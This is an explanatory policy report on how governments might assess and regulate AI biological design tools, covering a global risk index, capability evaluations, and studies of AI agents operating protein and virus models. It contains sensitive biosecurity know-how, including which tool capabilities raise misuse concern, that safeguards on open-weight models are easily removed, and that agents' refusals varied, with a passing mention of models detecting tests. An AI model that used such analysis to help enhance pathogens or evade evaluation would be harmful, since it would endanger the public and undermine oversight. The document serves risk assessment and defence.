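# How governments can respond to risks from biological design tools, from further assessment to licensing

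## What biological design tools are and what governments can do about them

Biological design tools are AI models that learn from biological data, such as DNA sequences and the measured shapes of proteins, and propose new biological designs, such as a stretch of genome or a protein that binds to a chosen target. They belong to a wider class called biological tools, which includes any AI model that learns mainly from biological data and does tasks in biological research. Scientists use these tools for many purposes, including developing vaccines and cancer treatments. Most pose little danger, but a few could help someone make a pathogen (a virus or microbe that causes disease) more harmful than those found in nature. Officials now have to decide what, if anything, to require of the people who build the tools.

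### What the tools do

The best-known biological tool, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts this shape from the sequence of amino acids. According to the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report on biosecurity policy, AlphaFold learned from roughly 150,000 known structures and can predict hundreds of millions more.

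Protein design works in the opposite direction. The researcher starts with a shape or function and looks for a sequence that would produce it. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, gives the example of a protein that dissolves well, tolerates heat and binds to a particular receptor. Two widely used design tools, ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, came from the University of Washington laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers.

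Genome models work on DNA itself. Evo 2, whose largest version was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, learns patterns in genetic code much as a language model learns patterns in text. It can generate new sequences and predict the effects of changing a gene. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that Evo 1 and Evo 2 had helped compose complete genomes, sixteen of which produced working bacteriophages, according to the Hindustan Times article *Silicon meets DNA*. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria but not people, and doctors may one day use them to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

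Writers disagree about which of these count as design tools. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, include AlphaFold 2, although it predicts the shape of a sequence it is given. The Belfer Center classifies Evo 2 as a "biological foundation model" in one chapter and as a design tool in another. Scientists can work without a settled definition, but officials drafting a rule need one because it determines who has to comply.

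Nearly all the tools are dual-use, meaning the same capability can be used for good or harm. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, an article by a bioengineering researcher in War on the Rocks, describes a company that used AI models to redesign the coat of a harmless virus so that it would carry DNA into brain cells. The company tested the virus in mice and hopes to treat conditions such as Huntington's disease. Someone could attempt similar changes in a harmful virus. Any measure to prevent that is likely to hinder work like the company's, at least a little.

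### How the concern differs from the concern about chatbots

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a general-purpose model, which handles many kinds of task and can operate other software. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra distinguishes chatbots, which produce text, from biological tools, which produce DNA and RNA sequences (or, in AlphaFold's case, structures).

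The main distinction in the policy debate, between chatbots and biological design tools, comes from Sandbrink. Chatbots mainly lower the skill needed for misuse by helping novices do what experts already can. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, also tried to make biological weapons and failed, which Sandbrink attributes partly to gaps in knowledge and practical know-how that an AI assistant might have filled. Design tools mainly raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst harm that the most capable people could cause. They might let a skilled team improve several traits of a pathogen at once, including combinations that evolution seems to discourage. They might also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to states, which have tended to avoid weapons that can harm their own side.

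Restrictions on access work best against opportunists. People with the training to exploit a design tool often have a legitimate reason to use one or the ability to get around the restriction, so Sandbrink put more weight on intelligence work, law enforcement, norms against biological weapons and checks on DNA orders. He still wanted governments to explore restricting access to some tools, partly because he expected chatbots to make design tools easier to use.

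That expectation has held up fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI agents can now operate biological tools and laboratory equipment. According to the War on the Rocks article, AI tools already let moderately skilled people make changes to existing viruses that used to take experts, but they probably cannot invent a wholly new virus. The distinction therefore still explains well where the added danger comes from, but it is a weaker guide than it was in 2023 to who can use a design tool.

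The worst harm that design tools could enable is also still mostly a forecast. Sandbrink described the risk as on the horizon and poorly defined, and in 2023 Moulange and colleagues knew of no public record of anyone using a design tool to cause harm. Anthropic has since disclosed five cases of users who concealed their countries while seeking help to enhance pathogens or toxins, but they were asking Claude, which is a chatbot rather than a biological design tool.

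Physical production is a separate barrier. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out that someone has to synthesise and evaluate an AI-generated design to learn whether it has any practical use. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) likewise finds that AI design does not replace experiments. Hands-on laboratory skill is hard to learn from written instructions, and the Belfer Center still considers the need for it a significant obstacle.

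It is harder to say how high the barrier is. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post from about 2024 for the research organisation GovAI, John Halstead estimates that thousands of people can already create viruses from scratch without AI. He says the price of made-to-order genes fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016. But the Belfer Center's figures, about $4 per DNA letter in the early 2000s and $0.10 today, imply a factor of forty. Neither source suggests that cost will remain a barrier for long.

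### Why the tools are hard to govern

Halstead identifies four policy-relevant features that distinguish biological tools from chatbots. His account of American rules is out of date, but these features don't depend on it.

Development of biological design tools is cheap and dispersed. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Moulange and colleagues estimated it for RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-structure model, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and actual speed. Eight chips running for four weeks at 62% of their capacity come to at most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. That would have cost about US$10,000 at September 2023 cloud prices, compared with a reported cost of about US$63 million for GPT-4.

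University groups can afford the smaller sum needed to build a biological design tool, and many have built one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a survey that found AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. When the White House sought voluntary commitments from developers of large general-purpose models, it could start with seven companies. The makers of biological tools are too numerous and dispersed for that approach, and a developer who dislikes one country's rules can move to another. Small academic groups also have less money and staff for compliance, so the same requirement burdens them more than it would a technology company.

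The link between training compute and risk is weak, or at least unproven. For chatbots, compute predicts capability well enough that regulators can single out the largest models. Biological tools vary much more in what they do, and Halstead warns that a small model trained on little data could give substantial help with one narrow, dangerous task. RoseTTAFold fell some 270 times below the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at which a 2023 US order required reports on biological models, so a capable model, though not necessarily a dangerous one, can fall far below such a threshold. Halstead bases his argument on the variety of the tools rather than on measurements of their risk, and he calls the value of compute as a proxy an open question. He expected cost to slow spending on the largest biological models, but if he is right about small models, risk would not slow to the same degree.

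Testing biological design tools can itself be dangerous. Red-teaming means trying to get a model to produce unacceptable outputs, to find out whether it can. Testers of chatbots mostly check whether the model passes on dangerous knowledge that experts already have, but a successful test of a design tool might produce a dangerous design that nobody had before. Someone would then have to make and study the design to learn whether it works, which Halstead thinks would probably be too dangerous and too expensive.

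Specialists draw different conclusions from this. Smith, Rose and colleagues did not think evaluations were a practical way to assess biological tools when they wrote *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. Moulange and colleagues put evaluations for dangerous capabilities among the seven most promising of the 25 measures they considered. Much depends on whether someone can devise a test that measures a dangerous capability without producing the dangerous output itself.

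Most biological tools are also released with open weights, which means anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine and modify it. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's outputs. Open release benefits science because other researchers can check the work and build on it. But anyone who has the weights can usually remove safeguards easily, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

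The norm of open science influences developers. Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a web server for non-commercial researchers. Scientists protested in an open letter, and within six months the company had published the code and made the weights available on request to eligible academic users. Not every developer follows the norm fully, though. EvolutionaryScale sells access to the full version of its protein model, ESM3, and gives researchers a smaller, less capable one, so at least some developers can withhold a strong model and still take part in open science.

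### The steps open to a government

Halstead proposes that governments start with a literature-based risk assessment. Officials would list dangerous capabilities, judge how much risk each would create, and then search published research for signs that released tools have them. This requires no new experiments or designs, so it is cheap and fairly safe. Halstead would still withhold the results from the public, because even a summary of published work could draw attention to dangerous capabilities.

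He lists possible responses if the findings cause concern: more thorough assessment, support for research on safeguards, voluntary guidance to developers, and new regulatory requirements. He adds that governments may eventually need a regime in which developers of especially high-risk tools seek approval before publishing. These options run roughly from least to most restrictive for developers, though his post covers them only briefly.

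Smith and colleagues urged three early steps on the UK government:

- The AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) should review the risks of biological tools regularly, using scientific literature and expert opinion.
- The institute and UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, should pay for and carry out research on technical safeguards.
- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology should write guidelines for responsible development and ask developers to commit to them voluntarily.

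They stopped short of regulation because they judged that nobody yet understood the risks or the remedies well enough to decide what it should cover. The three steps would build that understanding and some of the infrastructure that later rules would need.

The two proposals are not entirely independent. Halstead cites CLTR's work in favour of literature-based assessment and thanks three of the CLTR paper's four authors for their comments. CLTR wanted safeguard research and guidelines to start alongside the assessment, whereas Halstead presents them as responses to what an assessment finds. CLTR's timing is better, at least for research, because a government that waits for an alarming result before funding work on safeguards will have none ready. Voluntary guidance is more doubtful. Halstead describes scattered developers and strong publication norms, which gives reason to expect patchy compliance,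 and he concludes that any safeguards governments judge necessary will probably have to be legally required.

| Step | What it asks of a developer | How easily a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer assessment | Little: answers to questions, and access to the model if the weights are not public | Very easily, by stopping the work |
| Safeguard research | Nothing compulsory; developers may take part or apply for grants | Easily, by ending the funding; published methods remain |
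| Voluntary guidance | To follow stated good practice, with no penalty for declining | Easily, by withdrawing or rewriting it |
| Regulation | To meet legal duties, such as reporting or testing | Quickly if it rests on an executive order; slowly if it rests on a statute |
| Approval before publication | To wait for permission before releasing a covered tool, and perhaps to hold a licence with conditions | Slowly if a statute created it; permission to publish weights is final in practice |

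Halstead also recommends mandatory screening of DNA orders as an early step. That duty falls on the companies that make DNA, not on tool developers, so a government can pursue it whatever else it decides.

The entries in the last column depend mostly on each measure's legal form. The US reporting requirement of 2023 rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked when he took office in 2025, according to *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* in The Straits Times. Statutes last longer but are harder to correct. On Halstead's reading, the European Union's AI Act leaves out biological tools, and adding them would require an amendment involving the Commission, the Council and the Parliament.

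If a restriction proves unnecessary, a government can lift it, although researchers will not recover the lost time. A government cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. This difference is the main argument for acting before the evidence is complete. It is persuasive only for tools that would add seriously to the danger, so it depends heavily on accurate assessment of which tools those are.

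Neither Britain nor the United States has gone far down the list. The Straits Times reported in August 2026 that Britain had so far only issued guidance, though ministers were considering a law on DNA screening. In the United States, an order Trump signed in June asks technology firms for voluntary access to their models but does not require them to obtain approval. Britain's newest measure, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) on 24 October, commits £100 million of public money to an organisation, with up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisation will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, and the measure places no controls on the design tools.

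## Reading the first risk assessment

A government that wants to restrict only the dangerous tools has to identify them. The main public attempt so far is the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, which CLTR and the research organisation RAND Europe published in September 2025. It is a literature-based risk assessment, the kind that Halstead proposes as a first step. Officials can use the Index to decide where to look first, but it gives much less support for restricting a particular tool, mainly because it rates what tools can do and not how likely anyone is to misuse them.

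### How the assessors built the Index

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation (Zakaria, 2026), describes six stages in the assessment. The assessors defined categories of tool, searched for tools, cut the results to a shortlist, surveyed the field as a whole, scored individual tools and combined the scores.

The Index has eight categories. Four cover tools that mostly make or alter something: protein engineering, small biomolecule design, genetic modification and genome design, and viral vector design. (A viral vector is a virus that scientists have altered to carry genes into cells.) Three cover tools that mostly predict: pathogen property prediction, host–pathogen interaction prediction, and immune system modelling and vaccine design. The last covers experimental design, simulation and automation. The Index therefore covers biological tools broadly,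 not only design tools. A pathogen property predictor, for example, might use a genome sequence to estimate the chance that an animal virus will spread to people.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a 2025 catalogue of developers' safety statements that borrows some of the categories, places AlphaFold 3 in three of them. If a rule attached duties to a category, its drafters would have to decide how to treat a tool that fits several.

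A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The assessors shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, meaning capabilities among the most advanced of their kind. They then picked a "minimal set" of 57 from the shortlist to score, aiming to cover different tasks, model designs and possible misuses.

The assessors deliberately picked advanced tools, so the 57 are not a random sample. They gave 23% of them the highest rating, but an official can't infer from this that about 260 of all 1,131 tools are equally worrying. Other tools may also deserve the rating. About 310 shortlisted tools got no score, and assessors who choose for variety will probably pass over tools that closely resemble the ones they score. If a government restricted only the tools on the list, users might switch to one of the others.

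The assessors gave each of the 57 tools two scores. The first is for misuse-relevant capability, meaning what the tool can do that would help someone cause harm. The second is for maturity and availability, meaning how finished the tool is and how easily a stranger could get it. The assessors then combined the two into a composite score and used it to place each tool at one of three levels.

A risk assessment should account for availability because a capable model that few people can use adds less danger than one that anybody can download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Google DeepMind restricts its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers. Posting the same model online would increase the risk without changing the model's capability. The tiers in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise reflect capability, access and possible consequences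 together.

A composite score hides whether the developer still controls the tool, though, and officials need to know that to choose a response. A highly capable tool that its developer still controls needs good security and a careful decision about release. These measures won't help much if the weights are already online, and the government then has to consider later versions of the tool or defences elsewhere. Officials should ask for both component scores as well as the level.

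### What the three levels mean

The counts below come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a project page, and they match Zakaria's percentages.

| Level | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the assessors advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Take action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, after a follow-up assessment of each tool |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

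Zakaria asks governments to urgently assess the priority tools in more depth, including by hands-on evaluation, and to invest in safeguards and oversight. A Red rating is not a recommendation to ban or license a tool. The first step with a Red tool is to confirm that it can do what the assessors think it can.

An Amber rating involves more work than the word suggests, because each of the 15 tools needs a separate judgement from people who understand both the biology and the model, and few governments employ many such people. For the other 29 tools, "no immediate action" describes their priority on the date of the assessment, and their developers could add a capability or open up access the following month.

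Zakaria says that over 60% of the Red tools are open source, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the figure as 61.5%, or 8 of 13 tools. Governments have largely lost the chance to control who gets the current versions of those eight. The percentages are less precise than they look. If the assessors had moved one open-source tool from Red to Amber, the Red share would have been 21% instead of 23%, and the open-source share of Red tools would have been 58% instead of 61.5%.

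Protein engineering has the most tools in need of immediate action, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a hackathon on AI and biosecurity. This complicates regulation, because many of the medical benefits also come from protein engineering.

The 1,131 tools come from 76 countries, but the 57 leading tools come from only 24. The United States ranks first among contributors and the United Kingdom third. A group of 24 countries could feasibly negotiate an agreement, which would cover the leading tools of 2025 but not necessarily those of 2027.

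### Rating changes to viruses, and keeping the ratings current

RAND has also produced a scoring method that starts from the biology instead of a list of tools. *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* covers five viral functions, including host range (which species a virus can infect) and transmission. According to ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the method has two axes: how severe the effects of a modification could be, and how much technical capability a person would need to make it. The second axis captures uplift, the extra ability that AI gives someone, especially someone with less skill.

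Suppose a certain change to a virus once required an experienced team, but a capable graduate student could now make it with a new AI tool. The change becomes more worrying because it requires less skill, even though its severity stays the same. An official can record this without rating every tool that might have contributed.

This means the method goes out of date more slowly than the Index, because the functions that make a virus dangerous change much less often than software does. It is also better suited to decisions such as a research funder's, who usually has to judge a proposed experiment, for which a score for the modification is more directly relevant than a score for the software. However, the method is narrower, because it covers only selected functions of viruses and not toxins or bacteria, and a government cannot use it to identify which developers to contact.

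RAND is developing a Risk Index Observatory to keep the Index from going out of date. It eventually wants software to search the web for new tools in near-real time. A language model specialised in the field would then read the technical descriptions and make a first estimate of risk, and experts would review the tools that seem important. The public would see summaries on a website, while trusted governments would get the detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that developers could use to assess their own tools.

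The Observatory should shorten the delay between a tool's release and its first rating. It won't necessarily make the ratings more accurate, because the language model will read the same kind of technical description as human assessors. It also adds a new risk that the first screening will miss a dangerous tool. No expert may then ever look at that tool, and officials who trust the dashboard will take its absence as a sign that it is safe. RAND could measure how often this screening fails by having experts review a random sample of the tools that the software screened out.

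### How strong the evidence of risk is

Specialists disagree about how much danger biological tools add, partly because they ask different questions. In a 2025 study requested by the US Department of Defense, the National Academies asked what AI adds to an existing risk. They call this ΔAI, the capability uplift from AI-enabled tools in particular.

The National Academies concluded that available tools can design simple biomolecules such as toxins, including some that might get past the screening of DNA orders, but cannot design a new, working virus from scratch. A virus is more complex because it has to copy itself using a host cell's machinery and cope with an immune response that changes over time. To learn how a genome produces these abilities, a model would need a great deal of experimental data linking features of the sequence to replication, spread and disease. Nobody has such data,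 and they would be extremely hard to produce even for legitimate research.

An official can accept that no tool could invent a virus in early 2025 and still worry, given the Index, that several might help someone alter one. RAND's example of why some tools received a Red rating is that they predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Someone using such a tool would be altering an existing virus, which is a smaller task than inventing one.

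*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research on chatbots and biological tools, is more sceptical. It found that studies of the risk were at an early stage, often speculative, or weak in method and transparency, and concluded that the tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Most of the 57 tools in the Index came out in the 18 months before the assessors did their research, so the review probably could not have covered some of them. Its criticism of methods is still more relevant than its conclusion about risk, because the Index is itself a set of judgements about published papers.

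Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) reply to the review in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They use the biorisk chain, a model that divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. As they read it, the review counts a tool as a real contributor to risk only if the tool changes the outcome of the whole chain by itself. They think this standard is too strict, and they cite earlier mathematical work by Sandberg and Nelson to argue that a tool can considerably raise the chance of a successful attack by making several steps somewhat easier. They judge that the protein model ESM3 could make four of the seven steps easier.

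To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance of success to 75% for four of the steps, without completing any step by itself, the chance of completing all seven becomes 0.75<sup>4</sup> × 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or about 4%, which is about five times as high.

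Suppose that one of the other three steps has a chance of only 1 in 1,000. The tool still multiplies the total chance by five, but only from about 0.0016% to 0.008%. Qureshi and colleagues are right that small improvements multiply, but the result can still be small, as the sceptics say. The most important question is whether there is still a very hard step that the tools do not make easier. Qureshi and colleagues count building the agent among the steps that ESM3 could ease. That seems generous for the hands-on work, because people don't learn laboratory technique from a protein model.

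An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the evidence that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons "limited and contested". The 2026 edition mentions controlled studies in which AI systems gave substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but adds that larger studies are needed. Comparing AI with the internet makes more sense for chatbots, which replace a search engine, than for design tools. For design tools, the evidence of dangerous capability is fairly good in a few cases, but there is little evidence of how much real danger follows.

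### What the AI-designed bacteriophages showed

Sixteen working bacteriophages made from AI-designed genomes in 2025 have complicated the National Academies' conclusion. In the laboratory, the viruses infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria, and several were more infectious than the natural viruses used as templates, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025). The August 2026 announcement by Stanford and the Arc Institute seems to concern the same work rather than a second breakthrough.

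The experiment showed that AI can compose a whole viral genome, not only a single protein, so it is no longer accurate to say without qualification that AI cannot design a working virus. Some of the designs also outperformed natural viruses, at least by one measure in a lab dish.

The study did not show that AI can design a virus that infects people. The researchers had natural templates to start from and could test a design quickly and safely by adding it to bacteria. Nobody can test in that way whether a virus would spread between people or how ill it would make them, so the data that the National Academies described as missing are still missing. Greater infectiousness in *E. coli* is not evidence about human disease. Scientists with a well-equipped laboratory also had to build and test every design.

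The result should lead officials to expect AI to be able to design more complex viruses sooner than they had thought, though it gives little idea how much sooner. A briefing that mentions "sixteen new viruses" without adding that they infect only bacteria will alarm readers more than the work justifies.

### How an assessment can mislead

An assessment based on published papers is limited by what those papers report. Developers write them to show what their tools do well, so they may overstate a capability, and because they rarely test for misuse, they may leave out a dangerous one. The published results may also describe a different version from the one the public can download. Qureshi and colleagues rate the smallest version of ESM3, which is freely available, on the grounds that all three sizes have the same core functions, though they expect the larger ones to do better on hard tasks.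 That assumption is reasonable, but only a test would confirm it. They also acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, and they express them in terms from a scale used by British intelligence analysts, such as "realistic possibility", which make the subjectivity easier to see than a numerical score based on similar judgements might.

The assessors have not published the names of the 57 tools, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. Manlangit and colleagues think this is a deliberate precaution, and it fits Halstead's advice to keep such results private. To compare protein-engineering tools with existing American and British rules, Manlangit and colleagues had to assemble a substitute list from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group. They could attribute only 103 of its 361 protein-engineering models to a country. ProteinMPNN was missing, and ESM3 was listed under another heading.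 Before it acts, a government should get the names and the reasoning privately and ask independent specialists to repeat some of the ratings.

The Index is also more than a year old, and most of the field's leading tools were less than 18 months old at the time of the assessment. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a spring survey for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports steady, incremental progress in the tools since the previous survey, so a capability score from 2025 may be out of date but still useful. The skill needed to use the tools may be changing faster, since Teran also reports that AI coding agents have improved in ways that make computational biology easier to enter.

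Agents raise a further problem for any list of separate tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools, from scientific reasoning and planning through to laboratory automation. Two tools that need no immediate action on their own could then be part of a workflow that does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats risk tiers as dependent on context for much the same reason, and rates automated laboratory work as high risk because of its autonomy, whatever the quality of any single output. Updating the scores more often will not solve this problem unless assessors also rate combinations of tools.

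The Index does not estimate the tools' benefits. Two tools could both be rated Red even if hundreds of vaccine researchers depend on one and hardly anyone uses the other. The case for restricting the second would be much stronger. Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis among the improvements she wants in future assessments. Until assessments include this, officials can ask health agencies and research funders who uses each Red tool, for what, and whether a safer substitute exists.

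The most serious mistake would be to treat a tool's capability as the probability of an attack. The expected harm from a tool depends roughly on how many people would try to misuse it, how much it would raise their chance of success, and how much harm a success would cause. A capability score is evidence about the second factor and perhaps the third, but not about how many people would try. If almost nobody with the necessary skill wants to cause an epidemic, even a very capable tool adds little expected harm, although the worst case may still be bad enough to justify precautions.

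GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* illustrates the extra work needed to get from one to the other. It gives low, middle and high estimates of annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, along with estimates collected from six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The report presents this as a demonstration of a method and says the assumptions need better evidence. An official could use the Index's ratings in a similar estimate, but would have to ask intelligence agencies and the police how many people are likely to attempt an attack.

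## Assessing the tools of most concern more closely

The mildest response to a worrying risk assessment is to examine the flagged tools more closely before restricting any of them. The Index's ratings are based on published papers and expert opinion. A closer assessment adds capability evaluations, which test whether a tool can do a specified task of concern. This work is harder for the government than for developers, because officials have to design tests that are both safe and informative, and recognise when more testing will no longer help them decide.

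### How to run a closer assessment

A government should start with the 13 Red tools, but it also needs a way to identify newer ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), in its reply to a US request for comments, proposed scrutinizing three groups of biological models: those whose developers claim a capability of concern, those trained on highly sensitive biological data, and those that used more computing power than the threshold in the 2023 US order. Officials can often check a developer's claims and training data on the day of release. That would help with a tool such as RFdiffusion3, which came out in December 2025, three months after the Index. According to Teran's survey, it is open source, runs about ten times faster than its predecessor and does in one model what used to take several.

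Officials then have to describe the worrying capability specifically enough that a test could show that the tool lacks it. For example, testers can measure whether a tool "predicts which changes to a virus would help it evade immunity, and does so better than older methods", but "could help someone make a pathogen" is too vague to test.

The test itself should use a proxy, a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a good example. Earlier work, done only on computers, had shown that AI tools could rewrite proteins of concern so that the software used to screen DNA orders might miss them. Screening has since improved, but nobody had checked whether the rewritten proteins would still work. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues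 (2025) applied the same kind of redesign to safe proteins. The new versions had predicted shapes close to the originals but did not necessarily keep their activity. The researchers concluded that the tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection.

That finding gives officials some reason to worry less about one form of misuse, and a literature review could not have produced it. But Ikonomova and colleagues say such testing takes significant time, technical skill and resources. Using a proxy also adds uncertainty, because a dangerous protein may be easier or harder to redesign than the safe one that replaced it. Testers have to explain why they think the two are alike.

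A test result is evidence of added danger only when testers compare it with what people can do without the tool. If a competent biologist with ordinary software does as well, the tool adds little. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *ABC-Bench*, giving general-purpose AI agents and human experts the same three computational tasks, one of which was writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median expert on all three, although agents were weaker where the task required new reasoning than where they could draw on published protocols. However, a state weapons programme would presumably employ people who are better than the median expert.

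Biologists also have to judge whether a good score on a computer predicts laboratory results. They can sometimes do this from published experiments on similar designs, without making anything new.

Before testing starts, officials should decide who will see the results, because if a test finds a dangerous capability, readers could learn which tool to misuse and for what. The minister who has to decide what to do needs the conclusion and how certain it is. The developer needs enough detail to fix the problem, if it can still be fixed. Everyone else usually needs only the method and a general finding.

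### Whether to read or to test first

In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues at CLTR explain why they urged Britain to begin with literature reviews rather than tests. They point out that the tools differ too much for one test to cover them all. A test of whether a protein-design tool can produce new toxins would reveal nothing about a tool that assembles genomes. Each kind of tool would need its own test and its own specialists to run it.

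A government could limit itself to the riskiest tools, but Smith and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify them by developer or training compute. Even AlphaFold 2 took only about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train, roughly a thirtieth of the 2023 US threshold.

It was also unclear which step in making a weapon holds attackers back most, and therefore which capability to test for. The answer may depend on the attacker. A poorly funded group might gain most from a tool that makes a known pathogen cheaper to build, while a well-funded one might gain more from a tool that helps design something new.

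Smith and colleagues also worried that the tests themselves could create risks. To build one, testers may have to work out how to do part of a weapon-maker's job with the tool, and anyone who obtains the written test could then use it as a guide. Tests also take money and scarce skills. Smith and colleagues thought they were unlikely to be worth the extra risk and resources when officials can already decide based on papers and expert advice.

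CLTR then co-published the Index, and Zakaria's presentation called to "urgently assess" the priority tools through evaluations and red-teaming. This call is consistent with the earlier post, though it looks like a reversal. The post described a sequence in which a review identifies high-risk kinds of tool, red-teamers probe some of them, and their findings go into automated tests that can run on later models. If an automated result is worrying, the red-teamers may go back to look at a related capability. The Index is the first step, the review. It largely resolves the objection that nobody knew which tools to test, since testers can begin with 13 instead of 1,131.

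The other objections still stand, because the ratings do not show which step holds attackers back and the tests are still hazardous. "Urgently" may therefore be too strong for some of the 13 tools. If a tool's own paper already convincingly demonstrates the worrying capability, a government can skip the test and choose a response. Testing is most useful when a paper's claims are ambitious but backed by little evidence, or when the danger depends on whether the designs work in practice.

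### What happened when AI agents operated the tools

CLTR's post and the Index mostly assess the tools themselves. A RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026), suggests that this is no longer enough. It tested seven general-purpose models working as agents, which could search the web, run code and work through a task in many steps without help. Four were closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The other three, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, have open weights.

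The agents first had to choose a suitable biological tool for a job. Lee and colleagues wrote 61 questions and asked each one with and without a list of 53 tools. Thirty-two questions were about a function in isolation, such as generating protein structures. Many models scored around 80% on these, and six of the seven scored above 80% with the list. The other 29 described a project with some potential for harm, and many scores fell to between 30% and 70%.

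Part of that drop came from refusals and content filters, which stopped the leading closed models from answering many of the riskier questions. But models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the second set may have been harder.

The agents then had to operate two tools that the Index marks for immediate attention. The first, EVEscape, predicts which mutations might help a virus escape antibodies. Lee and colleagues removed the answers from the tool's published paper and had the agents reproduce results from it. With the second, the protein model ESM3, the agents had to redesign a harmless fluorescent protein and, separately, a surface protein from an influenza virus. Each model had ten attempts at each version of a task.

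Most models that attempted the EVEscape task could complete it, though not every time. The same was true of the best closed models in meeting all the scoring criteria for the fluorescent protein. The best open-weight models were not significantly less reliable on that protein. The agents had more trouble with the influenza protein because they had to combine data from different sources. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most of the work on viral proteins, or their filters blocked it.

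Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably improve the agents' performance. On the influenza redesign, they did worse as the instructions became more detailed. The result of a test that uses only one wording may therefore depend more on that wording than on the agent's ability.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI test in which the company's o1 model scored zero on a task using AlphaFold and a specially trained version of GPT-4o scored 10%. The tasks differ too much to calculate a rate of progress, but agents seem to have become much better at this kind of work.

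The ESM3 results are limited evidence of what agents can do. The scoring checked whether an agent ran the right functions and produced a sequence of a plausible form, such as one of the right length. Nobody tested whether the proteins would work, and the NIST study gives reason to think many would not. The agents also started with the software already installed and used the smallest version of ESM3. Lee and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their scores cannot establish how much an agent adds to what a biology graduate could do by reading the instructions.

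Other features of the study probably make the risk look smaller than it is. The agents worked alone from a single prompt, and one mistake often ruined a sensible attempt. A person watching could have caught some of these mistakes without knowing the tool well. Lee and colleagues could not say which way the results would shift if the models had detected that they were being tested.

The results for open-weight models matter most for policy. These models seldom refused and handled the basic operations about as well as the closed ones. A government therefore cannot rely on refusals by the big AI companies' chatbots to keep inexperienced people away from biological tools that anyone can download.

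Lee and colleagues published their scores and method but, as a precaution, withheld the selection questions, the exact prompts and the influenza designs. Governments could do the same.

### Testing the tool together with an agent

Many more people may be able to use a tool that only a trained computational biologist could run in 2025 once an agent can run it, even though the tool has not changed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, drew on the RAND study in its July 2026 brief. It argues that an agent and a tool may together have capabilities that testers would miss by examining each alone. It wants evaluations to cover choosing tools, working in many steps and repeatedly refining designs.

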